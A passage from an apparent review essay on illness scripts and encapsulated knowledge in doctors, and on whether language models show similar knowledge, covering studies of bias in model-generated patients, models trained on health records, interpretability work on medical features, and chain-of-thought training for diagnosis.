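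Sixth-year students who had seen more patients mentioned more enabling conditions (a strong correlation of 0.63). There was almost no relation among the doctors in training (0.10) or the family doctors (0.01). Custers and colleagues think that a doctor needs relatively few patients to build a script and that further patients add little to its contents, though they may strengthen it. The sixth-year students had seen an average of three patients per disease, so the first few may teach the most. The limit on the scale may also have hidden differences among the experienced doctors. The study included only 22 sixth-year students, and the keener ones may have sought out more patients and remembered more about them.

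Within each group, people also tended to mention more enabling conditions for the diseases they had seen more often. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.50, although with only 17 diseases just one was clearly significant. If this were only because lectures and textbooks give common diseases more attention, people should also have said more about the mechanisms of those diseases, but statements about the fault showed no such relation. This suggests that contact with patients especially adds knowledge of who gets a disease.

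Medical schools do not always provide much of this contact. Schmidt and Rikers cite a study by Wimmers and colleagues of a 12-week internal medicine clerkship in which students saw, on average, fewer than four patients and little more than one new disease a week. That adds up to fewer than 48 patients and perhaps a dozen or so diseases. Three or four patients with the same disease may be enough to start a script, but a dozen diseases is a small part of internal medicine.

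Which patients students see matters as well as how many. Schmidt and Boshuizen complain that teachers too often draw students' attention to rare diseases and strange cases of common ones. A student who spends one winter on a highly specialised ward learns which diseases are common there at that time of year, and could carry the wrong expectations into a family practice. Schmidt and Boshuizen also have the impression that students dismiss age or occupation as less "solid" evidence than signs and symptoms. Custers and colleagues recommend that students meet patients early, mostly people with common, unspectacular diseases, and that written cases leave out striking but irrelevant background. The skin experiment supports leaving out such background, because irrelevant details influenced the students even when they had the rules at hand.

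Practising on a mixture of diseases also seems to help. Schmidt and Mamede describe an experiment by Hatala and colleagues in which some students learned to diagnose heart tracings one diagnosis at a time and others practised on a mixture. Those who practised on the mixture did better on new tracings. In mixed practice, students have to decide which disease fits, as a doctor does with each patient, whereas students practising on one disease at a time already know the answer.

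Schmidt and Rikers consider it well established that doctors learn enabling conditions from experience and not from teaching. The studies they cite mostly compare people who differ in both experience and teaching, so these studies cannot rule out that good teaching would have some of the same effect. Custers and colleagues think that explicit instruction might speed up this learning. An experiment could test this by comparing students who practice making diagnoses from a photograph, a chart and a complaint with students who spend the same time reading about the diseases.

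Custers and colleagues note that even experienced family doctors may never have seen a patient with cancer of the head of the pancreas, or with an epidural haematoma, which is bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering. A family doctor has to recognise her first such patient from what she has learned from books, teachers and written cases.

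## Do language models know who gets a disease and how it usually looks?

A language model has learned about every disease from text and not from patients, like a family doctor seeing her first case of pancreatic cancer, though its training text is far larger than any doctor's reading. The text explains what goes wrong in a disease and what signs and symptoms result. It is less reliable about who gets the disease, because authors don't write about groups of patients in proportion to their numbers in clinics.

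### Illness scripts written by GPT-4

In *Expert assessment of ChatGPT's ability to generate illness scripts*, Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2024) had the July 2023 version of GPT-4 write scripts for 184 diseases that Japanese medical students need to know. They asked for six items of under 50 characters each: pathophysiology (the fault), epidemiology (which covers the enabling conditions), time course, symptoms and signs, diagnostic tests, and treatment. The prompt included three example scripts, one of them for shingles.

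Three general physicians rated every script from 1 to 5. A script that got full marks from all three received an A, meaning students could use it without changes. A script that lost one point received a B, and the rest received a C. There were 103 As (56.0%), 52 Bs (28.3%) and 29 Cs (15.8%). Psychiatric and cardiovascular diseases did worst, with Cs for 5 of 11 and 6 of 14 scripts, respectively.

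The physicians listed the errors they found but did not grade the six items separately. They listed the most errors for treatment, including GPT-4's recommendation to breathe into a paper bag for hyperventilation, which doctors no longer advise. Among the three parts of a script, the enabling conditions were the weakest. One script listed "Risk: Age" without specifying which age, others described a disease only as more common in certain ethnic groups, and the script for von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder, left out family history. For the fault, the physicians listed one mistake, about how chickenpox spreads. They also noticed that the symptom lists left out how often each symptom occurs, whereas every finding in INTERNIST-1's profiles had a frequency rating.

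Some of the vagueness probably comes from the 50-character limit. The raters had also helped design the study and had no scripts by doctors to compare with GPT-4's, so the grades show only that most scripts were good enough for beginners. GPT-4 is also several generations old. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes passing or near-expert results on medical examinations as established, so later models can probably state the contents of most scripts better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Enabling conditions are a harder test, because a script needs to include both the background fact and how much it matters.

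### Patients in the training text

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) examined where a model's associations between diseases and patient groups might come from. They counted how often words for a sex, race or ethnic group appeared near the names of 89 diseases in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train language models. For 59 of the 89 diseases, men were the group mentioned most often.

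They compared these counts with two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on The Pile. To find which group a model linked to a disease, they measured the probability it assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", in ten different wordings. They ranked the groups for each disease and compared the rankings with real US figures, which were usable for only 15 diseases. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was close to 0 for Pythia and Mamba. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the word counts than with the real figures, especially for sex, but their agreement with the counts was often poor too.

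Models with other training data did no better. Across versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, the highest tau was 0.32 and the median was −0.07. Training Llama 2 further on medical text did not correct its rankings. The language of the question also changed the answer. The largest Llama 2 model ranked Black patients first for 70 of the 89 diseases in English and for all 89 in Spanish, but ranked white patients first for all 89 in Chinese and French. The question was about America in all four languages, so at least some of these answers cannot reflect knowledge of American patients.

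The comparison with real figures is less conclusive than it looks, because the example sentence and the figures describe different quantities. "Patients are usually white" is a claim about the share of patients who are white, while the real figures were rates within each group. White Americans outnumber Black Americans several times over, so most patients with a disease can be white even if the disease is twice as common among Black people. In that case, a model that completed the sentence correctly would still get the ranking wrong. A sentence's probability is also different from a judgement about a patient. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", the latter being the chance of a disease before any test results.

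Nobody outside the company can repeat the counting for most commercial models because developers rarely disclose their training data, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes. Researchers have to study what the models produce instead.

### The typical patient, a thousand times

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with each of 18 diseases, 1,000 times per disease, and compared these patients with published figures for the United States. For sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. Of the multiple sclerosis patients whose sex it mentioned, 96% were women. For diseases about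 equally common in both sexes, such as colon cancer, it described men more often.

Changing the prompt helped little. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, the results hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it described too many women and Black patients for every disease. Mentioning Canada produced more white patients for most diseases, although Zack and colleagues describe Canada as more racially diverse than the United States.

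Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that produce a chain of thought before answering. They generated 36,000 patients and counted a group as misrepresented if its share was more than 20 percentage points from the real one:

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
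| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Diseases with at least one race misrepresented, of 18 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Diseases with the sexes misrepresented, of 18 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the prompts and conditions were not identical. Docking and colleagues told the newer models that the patients were American, which should have made the task easier. They examined a sample of 20 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no rates.

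The models could produce these results even if they had the rates right. Suppose two thirds of the people with some disease are women. If a thousand doctors each describe one typical patient, all thousand will describe a woman, though every doctor knows that men get the disease too. In script terms, each doctor has filled the slot for sex with its default value. Custers and colleagues got default values of this kind when they asked doctors for a typical patient. Docking and colleagues also suggest that models may produce prototypical cases rather than representative samples. This would explain why GPT-4 exaggerated real differences, but it fits less well with the surplus of men with colon cancer.

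A teacher who uses a model to write practice cases will give students an unrepresentative set of patients. Students who see only Black women with sarcoidosis may be slow to think of it in a white man.

### Asking for the rate itself

A more direct way to test whether a model knows how common a disease is would be to ask it. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using questions drawn from ten large US datasets on health, income, education, crime and other subjects. The health questions covered diabetes, blood pressure and asthma, among other topics. Some questions gave one background fact, such as a person's age, and others gave two to five.

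A score of 100 means the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real distribution, and 0 means they were no better than a blind guess. When the researchers asked for a probability directly, the best open models (which anyone can download) averaged 41 with one background fact and 33 with several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions. But a rule that ignored the background facts and always gave the true overall rate would have scored 46 on those questions. Plečko and colleagues calculate that if this rule had defined the zero point, every model would have scored close to 0. With web access, GPT-4.1 still scored 0 on each of 11 tasks where it had scored 0 without it.

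The scoring heavily penalizes errors on conditions that most people don't have. If 10% of people in every group have a condition, a model that answers 20% scores 0, the same as a model that answers that nobody has it. A model could therefore correctly rank diabetes as more common at 65 than at 25 and still score badly because its estimates are too high for every age. The benchmark shows that these models are poor sources of exact rates, but not that they get the direction of the differences between groups wrong.

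Exact rates matter if a system calculates with them. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system for taking a patient's history, asks a language model how many adults in a million currently have a given disease, and how likely a patient with the disease is to report a given symptom. Getting these numbers from a model saves the years of work that went into the ratings in INTERNIST-1. But under Bayes's theorem, an error in the starting odds changes the final odds by the same factor. In the earlier example of the woman with a fever, a model that overestimated the rate of malaria tenfold would put the odds after she mentioned her trip at 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 10.

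### Changing only the patient's background

An illness script is useful only if the patient's background affects the diagnosis by the right amount. Most studies of language models have tested the simpler case where background should have no effect. Zack and colleagues took 19 teaching cases in which the list of possible diagnoses should be the same for everyone, and changed only the patient's sex and race or ethnicity. In seven of the cases, this significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

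In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis, a common viral infection. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time the patient was white, but in only 42 of 50 answers when the patient was a Black man and 32 of 50 when he was Hispanic or Asian. In the other answers, it put gonorrhoea of the throat first. Real differences in how common sexually transmitted infections are between groups might justify some adjustment, but GPT-4 did not seem to be using real differences in frequency. Zack and colleagues found that it did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups that get it more often.

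*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model, on 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should not matter. When the vignette left out the patient's sex and the models had to guess it, all four labelled every psychiatric patient female and every urology patient male. When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases. The models also listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each patient. In 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis.

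*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models by adding a demographic prefix to medical questions without changing the clinical facts. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answers least often. OpenBioLLM changed them most often, and some versions of the prefix altered more than 60% of its answers. Of the 68 changes in MedGemma's answers whose direction the researchers could classify, 47 were towards more aggressive care.

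These percentages don't show how often the answers would have changed after a trivial edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this. When they switched the patient's sex in 919 medical examination questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the sex alone and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported models to be sensitive to patients' sex and to the style of the text. After they allowed for the effect of rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

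Their method can detect bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The medical results therefore probably reflect general instability more than a particular reaction to the patient's sex. The same applies to the lists of diagnoses in the study by Tsintsiper and colleagues, because they did not compare two versions of the same patient that differed only in wording. GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women also became much less alike when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random, so chance accounts for at least some of the difference.

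Random variation is less likely to explain changes that all go in one direction, as they did in the case of the teenager with a sore throat. But that was only one vignette with a 2023 model, and Yang and colleagues found that when race appeared to affect recommendations for pain treatment, harmless edits often had similar effects.

A model that changes its diagnosis in one case out of seven because somebody rephrased a sentence is unreliable, which is a problem for patients even if the model treats men and women alike. The instability also makes it hard to tell whether a model uses enabling conditions well, since random changes could hide an effect of the right size. The four versions of each case that Custers and colleagues wrote would make a better test, because they would show how far a model lowers its estimate when only the background is atypical. Researchers would also need real data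 on such patients to judge whether the change was right.

### Learning from records of patients

If text gives a distorted picture of who gets ill, developers can train models on health records instead. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe EHR-R1, a language model trained further on the records of 3.5 million patients, followed over time, to bring it closer to the frequencies found in real clinics.

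Others have left out ordinary text altogether. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which is built much like a language model but has a person's medical history in place of a sentence and diagnoses in place of words. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It uses a person's earlier diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to predict their rate of developing each of more than 1,000 diseases.

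The researchers measured how well Delphi-2M separates people who later get a disease from those who do not, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases for British participants it had not been trained on. This means that if one of two people of similar age later develops a disease, the model gives that person the higher risk about three times in four. When the researchers applied it unchanged to 1.9 million people in Denmark, the average fell to about 0.67.

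Epic, which sells health record software, and its research partners did something similar on a much larger scale, training models on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients (Waxler et al., 2025, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*). The models predict the next event in a patient's history, and by doing so repeatedly they can simulate how the patient's health might develop. On 78 tasks, including predicting diagnoses and disease progression, they generally matched or beat models trained separately for each task. Larger models trained on more data predicted better.

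Training on health records is closer to what a doctor learns from patients. The records contain many cases of common diseases and few of rare ones, as a family doctor's practice does, and they list events in order, which INTERNIST-1 could not represent. But the model's predictions depend on the population it was trained on, just as a student on a specialised ward learns to expect the diseases seen there. This may partly explain why Delphi-2M scored lower in Denmark, especially since it was trained on UK Biobank volunteers, who are healthier than the average Briton.

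But Delphi-2M has mostly learned enabling conditions. It can estimate that a 60-year-old smoker has a raised risk of a heart attack in the coming years, but it has no information about the pain he felt on the stairs this morning, so it cannot diagnose that pain. Epic's models use much richer records, but a record still reflects what a doctor noticed, believed and chose to write down. If a doctor mistakes the pain of early shingles for a strained muscle and the patient never comes back, the model learns the wrong diagnosis from that record.

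## Do language models form diagnostic concepts inside the network?

The tests described so far assessed what models write, but two models can write "sepsis" for different reasons. One may have memorised a passage that resembles the case. In the other, the fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure may together have activated something that stands for the disease. Only the second would resemble an internist who has condensed a chain of mechanisms into one clinical concept.

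To call this encapsulation, researchers would have to show that findings scattered through a case activate one internal state for the disease, even if the text never names it, and that other cases of the disease activate the same state. They would also have to show that the state affects what the model writes next and that the model can still get from the disease back to its detailed mechanism. Because encapsulation transforms detailed knowledge, the state should also have developed from such knowledge during training. Most published evidence concerns only whether such states exist and whether they affect the answer.

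### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each of the model's dozens of layers updates these lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. By the later layers, the numbers at the last token can reflect the whole case, and they determine which token comes next. This happens before the model writes a word, so it is separate from any chain of thought.

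The simplest tool for studying activations is a probe, a small separate classifier. Researchers run a few hundred cases through the model, save the activations from one layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether, for example, a doctor judged the case an emergency. If the probe also works on new cases, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, and the probe may have learned something else that happens to accompany emergencies in those cases.

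A probe finds only what researchers look for. Reading the activations one number at a time doesn't help either, because each number helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of entries from a long list, often tens of thousands, and it can use only a few entries at a time. This limit pushes each entry, called a feature, towards one recognisable meaning, which researchers work out by reading the passages that activate it most. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two of Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Some of the features corresponded to clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

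To find out whether a feature matters, researchers intervene by running the model on the same text with the feature forced up or down and checking whether the answer changes. A good experiment also tries random changes of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will alter some answers. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) treats probes and interventions as complementary, because a probe shows whether information is present and an intervention shows whether the output depends on it.

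### A case of preeclampsia that never mentions preeclampsia

The best-known medical example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, using a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder. One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask about.

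The findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure, but the prompt doesn't contain the word. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both important indicators of preeclampsia. Before it answered, features that respond to preeclampsia in other texts became active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself.

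Lindsey and colleagues then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features activate one another on the way to an answer. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure, then those for abdominal pain, headache and the liver results. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease, including the two that the model was most likely to name. Features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases were active at the same time, as a competing explanation. This is close to what script theory describes. Pregnancy is an enabling condition, and a doctor would also weigh it heavily, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after.

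When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms also became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, so the model had switched to a question that suited the competing diagnosis. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features, which the findings alone had activated, influenced the original answer.

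But the researchers had assembled this state by hand from several features. Some respond to the word, some to any discussion of the condition, and some to discussions of its symptoms. Suppressing that last kind may have directly made the model less likely to name the symptoms, without any step through the disease. The same paper reports a stronger test on a different subject. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. For the medical prompts, Lindsey and colleagues report only suppression. An equivalent medical test would insert the features for another disease into the pregnant woman's case and check whether the model asks about that disease instead.

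Lindsey and colleagues also present three other cases, with less tidy results. In the first, a woman gets a sudden severe headache at the gym, and the model asks about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain contribute to this question, but features for meningitis are also active, although meningitis is unlikely here. In the second, a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck seems to have meningitis. Features for the disease become active, and the model asks about a rash, which can accompany it. In the third, a 45-year-old man is increasingly breathless and has swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from both symptoms. Features for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply are also active, but hardly any of his symptoms feed into them. Asking about chest pain is a very good way to distinguish these two conditions,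 but they could not tell whether the model was comparing them. They conclude that it uses many rules of thumb at once, some more clinically sound than others.

They call these textbook cases and say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. An example with one patient also can't show that the same state appears for other patients with preeclampsia. Evidence from written reasoning is discouraging because *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports no consistent pattern across the explanations that models wrote for similar cases, even though their diagnoses were good.

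Lindsey and colleagues describe steps that lead from findings to a disease and then to further findings. None of these steps represents the underlying fault, which in preeclampsia is the damage to blood vessels that produces high blood pressure. A doctor who had encapsulated the mechanism would skip that step, but so would someone who had only ever learned which symptoms go together.

### Seventeen groups of diseases in eleven models

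Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for such states on a much larger scale. They studied 11 open models, five based on Alibaba's Qwen and six from Google's Gemma family, using up to 8,617 discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave. Professional coders had already recorded each patient's main diagnosis, and the researchers sorted these diagnoses into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory or lung diseases. They used half of the notes to find features for each group and the other half to test those features.

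At the best layer of each model, the best single feature for each group separated that group's notes from the rest with an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, where 0.5 is chance. Probes that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models, so one feature often contained much of the available information. Of the ten best features for each group in the Qwen models, typically fewer than one responded to notes from a neighbouring group, and only two or three responded to the name of a disease alone.

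Vaidyanathan and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that the features respond to the patient's clinical situation and not to vocabulary. Discharge summaries usually name the diagnosis and list drugs and procedures, so words like "stent" and "atrial" make a heart patient's note easy to recognise. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole note, including such words. The features also separated the groups almost as well in the earliest layers, where the model has barely begun to combine words. The study therefore doesn't test whether findings alone activate the state, as the preeclampsia prompt does. The groups are also much broader than diagnoses, since diseases of the circulation include heart attacks, strokes and varicose veins.

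The interventions had small effects. The researchers asked each model to choose the right group from a list of 17 and pushed its activations towards the correct one. In the Qwen models, this raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points, from between 11% and 58%. In the Gemma models, it rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points, and for two of the six the increase could have been zero. Random pushes had much less effect in the Qwen models, but about as much in two of the Gemma models. When three models wrote their own diagnoses, pushing them towards the right group produced one to two extra correct diagnoses per hundred patients, and pushing them towards a wrong group did harm. The method requires knowing the right group beforehand, which is realistic only if, for instance, the hospital knows which department is asking.

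In one Qwen model, steering the activations at the most effective layers changed the probability of the right answer by 0.283, compared with 0.022 at other layers where the groups could be decoded from the activations about as easily. Finding a concept in a layer therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on it there.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also asked a trainee orthopaedic surgeon and a medical student to compare pairs of answers about bone and muscle problems. They preferred the answer that had activated the relevant features more strongly in 56% of comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, they preferred it in 76%. Answers that stay on topic would probably activate these features more, so the result may reflect relevance more than sound diagnosis.

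### Information that may not reach the answer

A model could recognise that a patient is seriously ill and still give the wrong advice. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested this by giving two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen3 model 60 patient descriptions and asking how urgently each patient needed care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. They changed only whether the model had to answer with a single letter or could answer freely. The smallest model scored 17 points higher when it could answer freely, but the larger Gemma model scored 10 points lower.

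A probe on the activations for the description predicted whether the patient needed emergency care, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in every model and both formats. The researchers also followed three features per layer that respond to medical text. These were active on the description in both formats, but inactive at the last token before the answer letter in all 60 cases. At that token, the probe's AUC fell to 0.87 in the smallest model, 0.84 in the larger Gemma model and 0.53 in Qwen. In the two Gemma models, features that respond to the answer instructions accounted for more than 91% of the direct effect on the choice of letter that the researchers could trace.

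The inactivity of the medical features has limited significance, because they only distinguish medical text from other text and represent neither a disease nor its urgency. The larger Gemma model also got 82% of the letter answers right, so information about the patient must have reached the answer in some form that the researchers didn't track. Intervening on the features most closely tied to the answer format changed at most two of the smallest model's 60 answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore treat the features as a way to interpret the model, not as causes of its mistakes.

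In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and cases, 144 of which described a danger that needed action. The model flagged 65 of these (45%) in its answers, while a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

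The real gap is probably much smaller. An AUC and a share of detected cases are different measures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful number. The share of detected cases also rose to 73% when the researchers used a better method of reading the model's answers. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only told these two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83.

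The attempts to correct the answers mostly failed. Strengthening 20 features associated with danger changed no answers. This may be due more to the sparse autoencoder than to the model. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on about 63,000 tokens, and it used about 1,455 features at a time, whereas O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens and aimed for between 20 and 650. In a second model, Steerling-8B, whose developers had built in 33,732 named medical concepts, changing the concepts associated with danger worked no better than changing random ones. The best method, which pushed Qwen's activations towards those from cases it had handled correctly, corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

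These failures are compatible with the preeclampsia result. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a state that the model was already using, whereas Basu and colleagues tried to strengthen states that had not affected the answer enough. Basu and colleagues also intervened at a single layer, and later layers may have undone the change.

### One concept or many?

If encapsulation is right, an internist uses the same concept to recognise sepsis and to explain it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model's answer instead comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some much better than others, which can support, duplicate or drown out one another. We can usually assume that a person who explains a disease well will also recognise it. Queloz and Beckmann think this assumption is unsafe with a model, because explaining and recognising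 may depend on different mechanisms.

A model like this would resemble the two-worlds view of doctors more than encapsulation. It could explain the mechanism of preeclampsia correctly when asked and diagnose preeclampsia correctly in a patient, with no connection between the two. A good explanation therefore doesn't show that the model can unfold a concept. A better test would check whether features for the mechanism become slightly active while the model reads a case that doesn't mention it. Rikers and colleagues did something similar when they measured how quickly doctors recognised biomedical words after reading about a patient. With a model, researchers could measure the activations directly, but none of these studies reports doing so.

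*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) offers some indirect evidence about whether models arrange medical knowledge by clinical practice or by mechanism. It compared the activations that five models produced for prompts about different drugs. In most of the models, drugs grouped together more by the medical specialty that uses them than by how they act in the body. If encapsulation is right, experienced doctors should have a similar arrangement. But drugs used by one specialty also appear together in textbook chapters, so a model could learn this grouping directly from the text without condensing any knowledge of mechanisms. The paper also found that one model's representation of a patient's age changed abruptly between 17 and 18. This may reflect language rather than biology, since the body changes little at that birthday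 but writers stop calling people children.

Features are also an imperfect way to count concepts. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept into several features, or miss it. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of an earlier Claude model that could list every London borough, although researchers had found features for only about 60% of them. Results also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports that only 21% of the features in a model of patient records reappeared when those numbers changed. A model may therefore have a concept of a disease even if researchers find no feature for it, and a neatly labelled feature may not be a unit that the model uses.

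### What changes during training

Medical students learn mechanisms first and condense that knowledge as they see patients. A language model's training text mixes physiology, case reports and advice to patients from the start, so there is no obvious reason for it to learn in the same order. Finding out would require examining the model at different points in training, which no published study seems to have done for medical concepts.

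The closest work is on grammar. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares features in saved versions of the Pythia models from early and late in training. Early features tended to respond to particular words or pieces of words, and later ones to general categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the models' accuracy had stopped improving, so test scores alone would not have shown it. Sainsbury and colleagues also found features becoming more general, but from one layer to the next in a finished model, which is not evidence of development during training.

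*MedLLM* (2026) tracks a medical model during training but examines only its outputs. The model is tiny, with about 100 million parameters. With further training on medical text, it quickly got much better at predicting that text, but its average score on three question-answering tests stayed at about 30%, close to guessing. It learned to sound medical without learning the facts, though a larger model might learn both.

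A proper test would give the same cases, with the disease unnamed, to versions of a model saved at different points in training, and trace how the findings activate the features for the disease. If something like encapsulation happens, the early versions should rely on features for the mechanism. In later versions, the findings should activate the disease features more directly, but the mechanism features should still become active when someone asks for an explanation. Researchers could start with the public saved versions of Pythia, though these models are old and fairly small and may know too little medicine for the change to show.

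## Does a model's written reasoning work like an expert's?

Doctors who consult a language model cannot see its internal features, but they can read its chain of thought. Encapsulation makes it harder for a developer to make that text resemble expert reasoning by training the model on what experts have written. In the sepsis case, the internist's explanation took one sentence and the student's took a paragraph. Training on the internist's explanation would give the model a case and a conclusion, with few of the steps in between.

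The same thing happens in specialties that work with images. In *Expertise in clinical pathology* (Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015), 13 pathologists, 12 trainees and 13 second-year medical students diagnosed seven slides of bowel tissue and explained each diagnosis aloud. The students described colours and shapes and reasoned at length, while the pathologists described what they saw by naming diagnoses and used shorter chains of reasoning. The measure of reasoning was crude because it relied on counting words such as "because" and "so".

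Experts can fill in the missing steps when asked, as van de Wiel's internists did, but what they report may differ from what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this outside medicine, in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o conversations in which expert maths teachers had responded to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write down the steps the teachers seemed to follow. Novice tutors who read these steps wrote better replies than those who read the steps that expert teachers had described in interviews. Most of the gain came from how the tutors spoke to pupils, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

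### Is a long chain of thought like a student's explanation?

A model's chain of thought usually goes through the findings one by one and often explains mechanisms, so it looks more like the student's paragraph than the internist's sentence. Among doctors, a short explanation of a routine case is a sign of experience.

The length of a model's written reasoning depends largely on how developers trained and prompted the model, so it does not have the same meaning as it does in doctors. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models on medical examination questions. Two of the medical models wrote only about 21 words of reasoning per question, when about 160 was typical. They were also among the least accurate, so their brevity was not a sign of encapsulated knowledge.

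A model also writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain could be part of how it reaches the diagnosis, unlike an explanation that a student writes after making a diagnosis. Researchers can test whether the chain has this role by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Training on checked answers and on spelled-out steps

One way around the shortage of expert reasoning is to let the model write its own and check only the final answer. A well-known medical example is HuatuoGPT-o1, which Junying Chen and colleagues released in 2024. They built 40,000 examination-style problems with checkable answers. They first trained the model on worked chains of thought, then had it practise on problems while another model checked its answers. This method rewards reasoning that ends in the right diagnosis, whether or not a doctor would reason that way.

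Another approach is to have clinicians write out the steps they usually skip. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for *ASCENT*, a set of 3,078 stepwise problems made from 1,238 examination questions. They divided each case into the sections of a medical record, such as the patient's account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. For each section, the data set gives the new findings, the impression (the diseases or kinds of disease to suspect at that point) and the reason for it. A model has to give an impression using only what is known so far.

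Clinicians wrote only part of this reasoning. Four physicians annotated 680 of the questions, rewriting nearly all of a small model's drafts. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the reasoning for the other 558, and reviewers with medical training left 57% of those drafts unchanged. The reviewers may have agreed with the drafts, or they may have accepted plausible explanations because that was easier than writing out their own reasoning.

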